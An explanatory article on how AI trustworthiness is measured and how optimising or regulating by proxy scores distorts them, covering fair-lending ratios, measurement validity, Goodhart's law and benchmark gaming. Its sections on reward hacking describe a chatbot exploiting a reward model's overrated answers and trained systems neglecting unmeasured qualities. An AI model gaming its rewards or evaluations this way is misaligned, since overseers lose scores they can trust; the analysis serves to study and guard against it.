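# Measures of AI trustworthiness as optimisation targets and regulatory tests

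## What trustworthiness means and how it becomes a score

The trustworthiness of an AI system is the degree to which it merits reliance for a stated use. Nobody can observe this property directly, so developers, buyers and regulators use proxies, which are measurable stand-ins such as a model's accuracy on noisy inputs, the ratio between two groups' approval rates, or how often a chatbot refuses a dangerous request. Developers tune systems to improve these numbers and use them to choose among systems, and some laws and many proposals turn them into tests. Whether this works depends on how closely the number tracks the property, and whether it still does once people have a reason to raise it.

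### A lender and its candidate models

Upstart, an American lending platform, uses a machine-learning model to predict how likely each applicant is to default or repay early, and so how much cash a loan will return. In December 2020, after criticism of its use of applicants' education data, the company agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test the model as an independent monitor. The firm's last report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), describes the monitoring and its outcome.

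Upstart wanted accurate predictions, because the investors who fund its loans are sensitive to error. The advocacy groups wanted to know whether the model put Black applicants at a disadvantage and, if it did, whether another model could do the same job with a smaller gap. For the gap there was a formula, the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

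If a hypothetical lender approves 45% of Black applicants and 54% of white applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.83. The monitor considered a statistically significant gap large enough to matter when this ratio was below 0.90, and Upstart adopted that threshold. Upstart's ratio for Black applicants fell below it, and the monitor identified an alternative model that would have narrowed the gap.

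The parties then could not agree on how to compare the models' accuracy. Less discriminatory alternatives often score slightly lower on accuracy because developers built the original model to do well on that measure. Relman Colfax, the monitor, calculated a plausible range for the existing model's accuracy and proposed to accept any alternative that fell inside it. Upstart preferred to measure the difference in accuracy between the two models directly. These methods can give opposite answers from the same data. Suppose the existing model scores 0.800, with a plausible range of 0.790 to 0.810, and the alternative scores 0.795. The monitor's method accepts the alternative because its score is inside the range. But the difference between the models varies less than either score, because applicants who are hard to predict lower both scores together. If the plausible range for the 0.005 difference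 is 0.003 to 0.007, it excludes zero, so Upstart's method finds the alternative less accurate.

Upstart's comparison is the better way to find out whether a difference exists, but it doesn't show whether a difference of 0.005 matters to the business, which is closer to the legal question. The monitor's range doesn't quite show this either, because more test data would narrow the range without changing the business. The lender's own practice, which the monitor also discusses, may be a firmer guide. A lender that tolerates a 5% drop in performance before it rebuilds a model can hardly call a smaller drop unacceptable when it comes with a smaller disparity. The two sides never agreed, and Upstart declined the recommendation. The monitor warned that a lender who insists on equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, however elaborate its testing.

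*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) gives figures for a similar choice, based on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. Accuracy is measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer; guessing scores 0.5. In adversarial debiasing, a second model detects group disparities in the first and feeds back corrections during training.

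| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Model with adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

A lender who looks only at AUC chooses the neural network. If the ratio must be at least 0.80, only the debiased model passes, and if it must be at least 0.90, none of the models pass.

Neither column shows whether the people the lender turned away would have repaid. A low ratio may reflect unfair treatment or real differences in credit risk, and auditors cannot distinguish the two from the ratio alone. The group labels are also uncertain, because US law bars lenders from recording race for most non-mortgage loans, so auditors infer it from names and addresses.

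Regulators' priorities can also change while the model stays the same. US agencies long treated unjustified disparities of this kind, which lawyers call disparate impact, as possible violations even when nobody intended them. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims, in line with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and other agencies, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). That October, two civil-rights and community groups sued the Bureau for narrowing its fair-lending rule, according to their counsel's announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The formula for the ratio has not changed, but it is less certain who will act on the result.

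### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

An investor who buys Upstart's loans relies on the model, but she may not trust it. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. *Never trust, always verify* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) uses a common definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor it. A loan officer whose employer makes her follow a score she thinks is worthless relies on it without trusting it, and a customer can trust a system he never uses.

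Trustworthiness is a property of a system for a particular use. A model may be trustworthy enough to rank applicants for small personal loans but not to price mortgages. People can trust a system much more or much less than it deserves, so a survey of user confidence doesn't measure trustworthiness.

Some philosophers object to calling a machine "trustworthy". They usually start from Annette Baier's essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which distinguishes trust, which can be betrayed, from mere reliance, which can only be disappointed. Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk, but if he slept in he would disappoint them, not betray them. Only someone with motives and obligations can betray. Mark Ryan applied this to AI in 2020, arguing that systems can be reliable but that talk of trusting them shifts responsibility away from the people who build and deploy them. Amugongo,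 Asino and Bidwell go further in *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026). They draw on Ubuntu and other African communitarian philosophy to argue that trustworthiness is a relation among people, sustained over time, and that no system acquires it by matching a standard. On their account, people may have good reason to distrust a fully compliant system, for instance after long experience of surveillance or discrimination by the institution behind it.

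C. Thi Nguyen, by contrast, has argued that people do trust objects. A climber trusts her rope in the sense that she has stopped questioning it, and she can feel something like betrayal when it fails. Engineers have also long spoken this way. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) describes how two decades of computing research gave "trustworthy" a settled technical meaning, a set of properties such as reliability, safety, security and privacy, and extends that set to AI.

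Defining trustworthiness as merited reliance avoids the dispute over motives, since a rope has no motives and can still merit reliance. Institutions still matter under this definition. How far a lending system merits reliance depends partly on whether refused applicants can get an explanation and a second hearing, which no test of the model alone can detect.

### Two official lists

Governments have mostly followed the engineers in dividing trustworthiness into parts. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, lists seven characteristics. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI listed seven requirements in its 2019 ethics guidelines.

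| NIST | EU expert group |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Part of technical robustness and safety |
| Safe | Technical robustness and safety |
| Secure and resilient | Part of technical robustness and safety |
| Accountable and transparent | Accountability; transparency (two requirements) |
| Explainable and interpretable | Part of transparency |
| Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance |
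| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| No separate item | Human agency and oversight |
| No separate item | Societal and environmental well-being |

The American list, from NIST, focuses more on the AI system itself than the European list does. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as a condition the other characteristics depend on, and deals with human oversight elsewhere in the framework. The European group counts oversight and the effects on society and the environment as parts of trustworthiness, and it wants trustworthy AI to be lawful and ethical as well as robust. A credit model could do well on most of the NIST list even if nobody at the lender had the authority to overrule it, but that would be a separate failure on the European list.

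Some of these items are much easier to express as numbers than others. Accuracy has standard formulas, and so do several versions of robustness, fairness and privacy. Wing points out that transparency and ethics have no formal definition yet and may never get one. According to *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024), policymakers do not agree even on what robustness is, how to measure it or how much of it is enough. A developer who works only with items that have formulas will therefore cover only part of either list.

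### From a concept to a number

Social scientists have for decades measured concepts that can't be observed directly, such as ideology and democracy. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a social science measurement framework to AI. It has four levels: a background concept, a systematised concept, a measurement instrument and the measurements themselves. Moving from each level to the next involves a choice, and fairness in lending illustrates these choices.

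The background concept is everything people mean by fair lending. Some mean ignoring race altogether, while others mean similar approval rates, equal prices for equal risk, or a proper hearing for anyone the lender refuses. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call fairness an essentially contested construct. A construct is the unobservable property that a measure is meant to capture. Even at this stage, an audit of a credit model assumes that unfairness would show up in the model's decisions, although advertising and debt collection can be unfair too.

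A systematised concept is an explicit definition that connects the idea to something observable. Using one assumes that the definition keeps the part of the idea that matters, but reasonable definitions soon conflict. For example, a lender might have 100 applicants from each of two groups, of whom 80 in the first and 60 in the second would repay. If a perfect model approves exactly those people, the adverse impact ratio is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. To reach 0.90, the lender must approve 12 people in the second group who will default, or turn down 14 in the first who would repay. Someone who defines fairness as equal treatment of equal risks sees nothing wrong with the perfect model. Someone who thinks past discrimination produced the difference in repayment may well see a problem, and better calculations would not settle their disagreement.

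The instrument is the procedure that produces the numbers: the data fields, the classifier and the scoring rule. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) starts from the definition of equal prices for equal risk and builds a test on profit. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to each group should earn about the same return, so a higher return on one group's loans means the lender is overcharging that group. The test assumes that the lender seeks the same return from everyone, but the lender in this study aimed for higher returns on riskier loans. The researchers checked and found that this could not explain the gaps between groups. They also had to assume that inferred race and gender were accurate enough to use.

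Finally, scores are specific to the data they were computed from. On 79,251 loans that one unnamed platform made in 2019, the annual return was 7.7% for Black borrowers against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and 8.3% for men against 9.1% for women. Black borrowers and men had, on average, paid less than their risk warranted. Coots and colleagues could not see the platform's own risk score, so they rebuilt it from the same inputs. They found that a model that did not use race or gender underestimated default among Black borrowers and overestimated it among women. Applying the result to other loans assumes that they resemble this sample. The data also cover only people who received loans, so the test would miss a lender who refused minority applicants at random and priced the rest fairly.

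The law forbids giving the model applicants' race and gender. Using them to correct its errors would, by one estimate, lower the approval rate of Black applicants by about three percentage points and raise the rates of most other groups. Applicants with equal risk would be priced more equally, but the adverse impact ratio would get worse. Anyone who reports that a model "became fairer" therefore has to state which definition of fairness they are using.

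Wallach and colleagues argue that developers of AI tests often skip the middle of this chain and go straight from a broad idea to an instrument. Two well-known benchmarks for stereotyping in language models defined a stereotype only loosely and left crowdworkers to decide the rest, such as whether a true generalisation about a group counts. Writing the definition down separately also has a political use, because people who could never audit code can still object to a definition.

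Software engineers make a related distinction between a requirement and a specification. A requirement describes what should happen in the world, such as creditworthy people getting loans whatever their race, while a specification is a condition one can check at the machine, such as the ratio on last quarter's applications being at least 0.90. Roth and colleagues apply the distinction to AI and describe the specification as an imperfect proxy for an isolated aspect of the requirement. The right specification also varies with the use. Wing gives the example of an image model that recognises cars. On the road, it should recognise a car whether or not the door is dented. In a factory's quality control, it should react to the dent, so a model that passes the road test for robustness is useless there.

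Hildebrandt (2022), in *The Rule of Proxies in Data Science*, warns that people can come to treat the measurable quantity as the real thing and the original idea, such as justice, as a vague approximation of it. They then lose sight of the choice of proxy and of who made it. She proposes using law to make that choice visible and open to challenge.

### Repeatable and still wrong

Two questions about a score need separate answers. Measurement reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct that people take it to measure. Jacobs and Wallach liken the first to precision in statistics and the second to freedom from bias, and a simple model makes the difference plain:

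measurement = true value + bias + random error

Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error but does not reduce bias. If the random error has a standard deviation of 5 points and the bias is 8 points, the average of 100 measurements will usually be 7 to 9 points from the true value.

An unreliable measure is often easy to spot. Jacobs and Wallach recount the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, a bigger change than anyone's teaching could explain. A measure that is consistently wrong is more dangerous because its errors are harder to notice. US health systems have used models to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and many of these models used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. There is little reason to doubt that this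 measure is repeatable, since costs come from billing records, which add up to the same total every time. But costs also depend on access to care. Black patients had incurred very different costs from white patients with comparable needs, and only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black. Because the bias differs between groups, comparing them doesn't cancel it out.

Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for validity. A score has face validity if it looks plausible, and content validity if it covers the important parts of the concept. It has convergent validity if it agrees with other sound measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it differs from measures of different things. It has predictive validity if it helps to predict related outcomes, and hypothesis validity if it confirms what people already know about the concept. Consequential validity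 concerns what happens when people use the score. Care costs look plausible, but they fail on discriminant validity because they partly measure access.

Measures can agree and still be wrong. Several tools that American courts use to predict reoffending count arrests as crimes. Their scores would probably agree, but this would be little evidence that they are valid, because all of them inherit the same errors about who gets arrested. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) raises the same questions about language models that grade the output of other models, and these graders could also share errors. The paper takes its components of validity from Jacobs and Wallach, who stress that validity is always a matter of degree.

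### Diagnosing, optimising and governing

People use a score to diagnose a system when they look for where it fails. They use it to optimise when they train a system to raise the score, and to select when they pick the candidate with the highest score. They use it to govern when they attach consequences to it, such as a pass mark, a place in a ranking or a reward. The adverse impact ratio served all these purposes at Upstart. The monitor used it to find a disparity, the company developed a debiasing method to reduce such disparities, and a ratio below 0.90 came to require a search for alternatives.

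Researchers seldom say which use they intend for a measure. Roth and colleagues examined 74 prominent papers, from 2018 to mid-2023, that measured properties such as fairness or robustness. In 62 of them, the researchers also tried to improve scores on the measure, and in 48 they examined how this affected other measures. Fifty-nine papers gave no advice on how developers should use the measure, and three recommended it for debugging, which is a form of diagnosis.

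This omission matters because evidence that supports one use of a measure may not support another. Suppose a study finds that lenders with higher adverse impact ratios treat applicants more fairly, by some careful independent standard, but covers only models that nobody had built to score well on the ratio. The study would justify using the ratio to spot possible unfairness. A developer who wants to raise the ratio can look for better information on applicants with thin credit histories, so that the model finds more of those who would repay. She can also raise it by turning down good applicants from the comparison group, and the study had no reason to include models that do this. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people make it a target.

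Governing by a score requires further evidence that the cut-off is meaningful, that scores from different firms are comparable, and that random error does not decide who passes. If a lender approves 45% of 400 applicants from the protected group and 50% of 4,000 others, the ratio of its approval rates is 0.90, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 1.01. That uncertainty is tolerable in a diagnosis, where the next step is to look closer, but if the pass mark were 0.90, whether the lender passed would depend largely on chance.

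A firm subject to a rule also controls much of what the score takes as given. Relman Colfax cautions that a lender's marketing can screen people out before they apply. In the earlier example of two groups of 100 applicants, the lender approved 80 from the first and 60 from the second, a ratio of 0.75. If it now advertises so narrowly that only 50 people from the second group apply, and it approves 40 of them, that group's approval rate rises to 80% and the ratio to 1.00, but 20 fewer people get a loan.

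## Why selecting on a score weakens what it says

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about monetary policy, that statistical patterns tend to break down when somebody tries to use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording about measures and targets. Neither version explains why the patterns break down. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, and a remedy for one often does nothing about the others.

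The simplest form of Goodhart's law is regressional Goodhart, which comes from noise. Suppose a hospital tests 20 diagnostic models on degraded scans and buys the most accurate one. The winner is probably robust, but it was probably also lucky on the test, so it will do somewhat worse in use than its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases unlike those on which anyone checked the measure. Among the credit models lenders ordinarily use, a higher adverse impact ratio may well go with fairer treatment. But a lender can also get a ratio of 1.00 by approving everyone, and the data used to check the measure included no lender that did this.

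Causal Goodhart happens when someone intervenes on the measure without acting on the property it is meant to track. Suppose vision models trained on varied photographs do better both on artificially blurred test images and in real fog. The blur test is then a fair guide to performance in fog. If a developer adds the same artificial blur to the training images, the score goes up, but performance in fog may not change, because a good blur score doesn't cause good performance in fog.

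Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own, such as a vendor who gets hold of the test questions and trains its model on the answers. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

### The best of a hundred

Noise is the easiest of these to calculate. Let each candidate model have a true quality V, and let its score U be that quality plus an error:

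U = V + error

Assume that V and the error are independent and normally distributed, that V has mean μ, and that the error averages zero. Let r be the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality:

r = variance of V ÷ (variance of V + variance of error)

With normal variables, the expected value of V rises in a straight line with U, and the slope of the line is the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U. Because the error is independent of V, this covariance is simply the variance of V, so the slope is r:

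expected V, given U = μ + r × (U − μ)

If the mean is 0 and both variances are 1, r is 0.5 and the standard deviation of the scores is 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 100 candidates scores about 3.55 on average. Its expected quality is half of that, about 1.77, and the other half of the score is due to luck.

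Selection still helped a great deal here, even though the winner's score was inflated. If the developer tests the winner again on fresh data, it should score about 1.77, because the new error is as likely to be negative as positive. A model picked at random has an expected quality of 0, and even choosing by true quality would have yielded only 2.51.

In this example, the score's correlation with quality is 0.71 across all candidates but only about 0.30 among the top 1%. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that when errors are normally distributed, the correlation falls towards zero as the selection threshold rises, even though expected quality keeps increasing, a case they call benign. A test can therefore separate strong models from weak ones but still rank the top models poorly.

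A developer can estimate r by scoring the same candidates on two tests with independent errors, since the correlation between the two sets of scores equals r. If both tests share a quirk, the quirk counts as quality and the estimate is too high, because the correlation measures reliability rather than validity.

Public leaderboards show the same effect. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best, and Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points.

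Picking the best-scoring version can raise a company's score even when the versions are identical copies of one model. The copies have the same quality, so any gain is error. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, compare each extra copy to a lottery ticket. Extra copies are worth submitting because competing models are so close. At the time, the top model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, and Arena typically had tens to hundreds of votes for each pair. The paper proposes that each company also submit a ranking of its own models. Where the votes contradict that ranking, the affected models all get the lowest of their scores, so a lucky copy can't overtake the one its maker ranked first. The paper proves that, under this rule, the most a company can gain from copies shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per pair.

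### When more selection makes things worse

The reassuring result above depends on very large errors being very rare, as they are in a normal distribution. Suppose instead that everything else stays the same, but one candidate in 1,000 gets 10 extra points through a fault in the test, perhaps because the answers were in its training data.

| Candidates | Winner's expected quality, normal error only | Winner's expected quality, with the rare fault |
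|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.97 |

Among 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the fault, and a faulty candidate is selected almost regardless of its quality. A developer who searches ten times as many candidates therefore ends up with a worse model.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this for heavy-tailed errors, meaning errors whose extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. They write the score as V + X, where X is the error, and consider candidates that score at least t. As t rises, the expected quality of these candidates returns to the ordinary average of V if:

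- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, which means that two independent errors together exceed a very high bar about twice as often as one error alone does;
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, so that for some power p greater than 1, tᵖ × P(V > t) ÷ P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

The second condition means that when a sum of errors is huge, one error usually accounts for nearly all of it. Lognormal and Pareto distributions satisfy this condition. Under all three conditions, a candidate with an extremely high score almost certainly has an extremely large error, and picking it is no better than picking at random.

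They also prove that, under other conditions, expected quality rises without limit as the bar goes up. This happens if the error X is independent of quality V, P(X > t + 1) ÷ P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, as it does for normal errors, and V has a finite mean but no upper limit.

This also matters in training. Developers often train a chatbot to get high scores from a reward model, a second model that rates its answers, and add a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The chatbot can get a very high average score from answers that the reward model vastly overrates, while giving them so rarely that its overall behaviour barely changes. The two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, which is somewhat reassuring. But they did not search every possible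 text, and they doubt that the errors of real reward models are independent of quality.

When a test's error depends on a model's quality, light tails are not enough to make high scores reliable. One of their counterexamples amounts to a test that measures very good and very bad models perfectly but is noisy for middling ones. Although its error averages zero at every level of quality, nearly all the models that score above a very high threshold will be middling ones with large errors, because models good enough to earn such a score are even rarer.

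Errors can also run against quality, for instance if a judge rewards confident bluffing and weak models bluff more. With normal variables, the slope r then becomes:

(variance of V + covariance) ÷ (variance of V + variance of error + 2 × covariance)

where the covariance is between quality and error. If quality has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and the covariance is −1.5, the slope is −0.25, so the higher a model scores, the worse it probably is. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that this reversal cannot happen with normal variables as long as quality varies more than the error does. With a heavy-tailed error it can be much worse. They construct a case in which large errors go with low quality, and selection drives expected quality down to its minimum.

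### Can a proxy be impossible to game?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a developer could optimise a proxy without limit and without risk. They call a proxy hackable if, for some pair of policies (ways of behaving), one earns more proxy reward and the other earns more true reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy never lowers the true reward.

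One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. If she rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms, even though she would prefer the second. If she rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms earns more proxy reward but less true reward than another. Roughly, an owner can leave things out of the reward as long as together they matter no more than any single thing she includes.

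But this safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic every other day on average scores 0.5 a day on the two-room proxy and 0.5 on the true reward. One that cleans the kitchen every day scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

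A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward rises in a fixed direction through the space of possible behaviour. Unless the proxy and the true reward rise in the same direction, some change in behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't prevent this.

When the set of policies is finite, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a perfect copy of the true ranking. A developer who picks from a few finished models could therefore have a safe proxy, a possibility she lacks when she trains a model by small adjustments. But she can't tell from this result whether her own proxy is safe.

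The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. It counts a disagreement between the proxy and the true objective even if no training process would find it. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing score would undervalue doing so. Their theorem rules out a guarantee against gaming without showing that gaming will happen.

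### Effort that nobody measures

A score also affects where developers put their effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who can measure only some of what a worker does. They begin with the dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

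In a simple version of the model, the worker divides her attention between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The cost to her depends only on the total, so attention to one task makes attention to the other more expensive. Her pay is:

pay = fixed wage + bonus rate × measured performance

If the bonus rate is above zero, only extra time on the measured task raises the worker's pay, so she puts all her attention into that task. If the job is worthless without the neglected task, the employer does best to set the bonus rate to zero and pay a fixed wage.

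This result assumes that people will do a limited amount of work without a bonus and will divide it among tasks as their employer asks. That is plausible for many teachers. But a company with no interest of its own in safety would do no safety work for a fixed payment, so the argument against rewarding measured safety is weaker for such a company.

In the model, a bonus does less harm when work on the measured task makes the other task easier, so the employer should reward that work more strongly. Detailed logs, for example, may help engineers both pass a robustness test and investigate failures that nobody tests for. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving one worker the tasks that are easy to measure and another worker the rest. An AI company could follow this advice by assigning untested hazards to a team whose pay doesn't depend on benchmark results.

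Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove that if a score influences how a trained AI system divides a fixed amount of effort, unmeasured qualities get no more than the ideal share, and usually less. Suppose a system divides 100 units of effort between two equally important qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split is 50/50. If the score covers only one quality and has half the influence on behaviour, their formula gives a split of 80/20. The measured quality rises by 26% and the unmeasured one falls by 37%, so the score improves even though the total falls by 5%.

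Fixed total effort is a strong assumption for companies, because a reward can also bring in new effort. A developer who would have spent 40 units without a reward, split evenly between the two qualities, might spend 100 with one. The same 80–20 split then leaves the unmeasured quality unchanged and greatly improves the measured one.

Wang and Huang expect the unmeasured share of behaviour to grow as AI systems use more tools, because tools can go wrong in combination. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. If a constant fraction of the pairs needs its own test, and testing budgets grow more slowly than the number of pairs, the tested share shrinks towards zero.

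### When a score rewards real improvement

Not all effort to raise a score is gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a scoring rule can lead people to choose the effort the evaluator wants. In their classroom example, a student's grade depends on a test and homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each.

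Studying raises both marks, but it raises each one more slowly than cheating or copying does. If only the test counts, the student cheats. But if both marks count equally, she studies, because an hour of studying adds 4 points to the total and an hour of cheating or copying adds 3. As long as marks rise in proportion to effort, she will choose to study whenever the test carries between one third and two thirds of the weight.

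Changing the weights cannot always make the student study. If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each mark, she could get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, and have 20 minutes left over. No grading rule that rewards higher marks could then make her study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some weighted sum of the measures can encourage the desired kind of effort unless other kinds can match it on every measure with less total effort, in which case no rule that rewards higher scores can.

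A lender's developers face a similar choice. They can raise the adverse impact ratio alone by turning down good applicants from the comparison group, or raise measured accuracy alone by tuning the model to a familiar test set. Collecting better data on applicants may improve both numbers, though more slowly. A rule that counts only one number favours the shortcut that raises it, while a rule that balances both may favour collecting better data.

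Adding measures helps when real improvement raises all of them and each trick raises only one. It helps much less against a trick that raises every score, such as training on the answers to every test. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats a leaderboard with many tests as an election in which each test is a voter, and calculates how many tests a developer must train on to rank first. Finding the smallest such set of tests is computationally hard in the worst case, but it was feasible for specific leaderboards, so the difficulty offers little protection.

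The evaluator also needs to know roughly how effort turns into scores, which is hard when developers keep finding new tricks. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes how Harris and colleagues extended the classroom model to several rounds. In their model, real improvement carries over from one round to the next but gaming doesn't, so an evaluator who tests repeatedly can encourage a wider range of good behaviour.

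### The pull of a pass mark

When a test has a pass mark, a small change in the score can be worth a lot or nothing. Suppose the mark is 80 and passing is worth 10 to a developer. Real improvement costs 4 and reliably adds five points. Manipulation, such as repeating a noisy test and reporting the best result, costs 1. It gets a model that starts at 79 a pass 80% of the time, one that starts at 77 a pass 20% of the time, and one that starts at 70 never passes this way.

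| Starting score | Net gain from improving | Net gain from manipulating | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −4 | −1 | Do nothing |
| 79 | 6 | 7 | Manipulate |
| 77 | 6 | 1 | Improve |
| 70 | −4 | −1 | Do nothing |

The developer just below the threshold has the most to gain from cheating, while one a little further down has a reason to make real improvements. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) reports the same pattern in a more general model, where those close to the threshold prefer cheap, uncertain manipulation to costly, certain improvement. When improvement is expensive enough, everyone who acts chooses manipulation. In the example, this happens if improvement costs 9.5 instead of 4.

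Repeating a test mainly helps models whose true score is just below the pass mark. A model one standard error below it passes a single test 16% of the time, but passes at least one of ten independent tests 82% of the time. For a model three standard errors below, ten attempts raise the chance of passing at least once to only about 1%. A pass is therefore least informative about models near the pass mark, where the evaluator most needs the test.

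A pass mark gives no incentive to raise a score that is already well above it. A lender with an adverse impact ratio of 0.97 gains nothing under a 0.90 rule by going higher, and if a lower ratio is more profitable, it has a reason to let the ratio fall towards 0.90. However, a pass mark creates less pressure towards extreme scores than a ranking does. Only first place wins a ranking, so developers keep pushing the score into the range where rare errors and untested relationships matter most.

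Using several levels can maintain incentives over a wider range. In simulations, *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) found that a six-level scheme with promotion and relegation eliminated gaming, but only when the designer understood the participants well. When the designer overestimated by 10% how well participants retained their improvements, gaming returned to 100% and the designer lost 82% of the benefit. Levels that were too ambitious made honest effort not worthwhile, so modest ones were safer.

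### When optimising a proxy is safe enough

How far a developer can optimise for a proxy depends first on how much the resulting models differ from those used to check it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) builds this into its definition of reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy nonetheless does worse than that base policy on the true reward.

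The developer can check for this as she goes. If errors are normal and independent, the winner's score on a new test should fall by about as much as r predicts. A much larger fall suggests rare large errors or gaming. The new test should use a different method as well as new data, because the same method may repeat the same mistake. When she trains against the proxy, she can keep a second measure out of the training and stop training when that measure no longer improves.

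When other people decide where to put their effort, real improvement also has to be their easiest way to a better score, and any important quality the score leaves out needs other protection. In *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) study organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data. They recommend mixing public and private tests and adding audits and sanctions, which must be strong enough to deter gaming without discouraging useful cooperation. Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that secrecy is a good defence, because people can infer a hidden rule from its decisions and insiders learn it sooner than others. Private questions that change regularly are less vulnerable to both problems than a secret formula.

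A lender meets most of these conditions if it compares five existing credit models by adverse impact ratio and then measures the chosen model again on the next quarter's applications. It meets very few of them if it trains thousands of models to reach a ratio of 0.90 on one fixed set of past applications.

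## Tuning and choosing models with trustworthiness as an objective

A lender that trains thousands of credit models on the same past applications is usually running a hyperparameter search. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the size of a neural network or the number of passes it makes through the data. Training then finds the model's weights. Nobody can tell in advance which settings will work best, so software tries many and keeps those that give the lowest error. In automated machine learning, the software also chooses the algorithm and prepares the data. Since the late 2010s, researchers have made such software search for fairness, simplicity and robustness as well as low error, and more recently some have added agreement among explanations.

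### How a second objective enters the search

With a single objective, the search looks for:

λ* = the settings λ with the lowest c(λ)

where c(λ) is the error of the model that those settings produce. Developers usually split their data into three parts. They train on the first, compare settings on the second, called validation data, and measure the chosen model once on the third, the test data, because selection inflates the winner's validation score.

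Every trial means training a model, so search methods differ mainly in how they choose what to try next. Random search draws settings at random. Evolutionary algorithms alter and recombine the best settings so far. Bayesian optimisation fits a fast statistical model to the results and uses it to predict which settings look promising. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Karl, Pielok and colleagues, 2022) surveys versions of these methods that handle several objectives at once. Each choice of settings λ then has several values to minimise, c₁(λ), c₂(λ) and so on, and one choice seldom has the lowest value on all of them.

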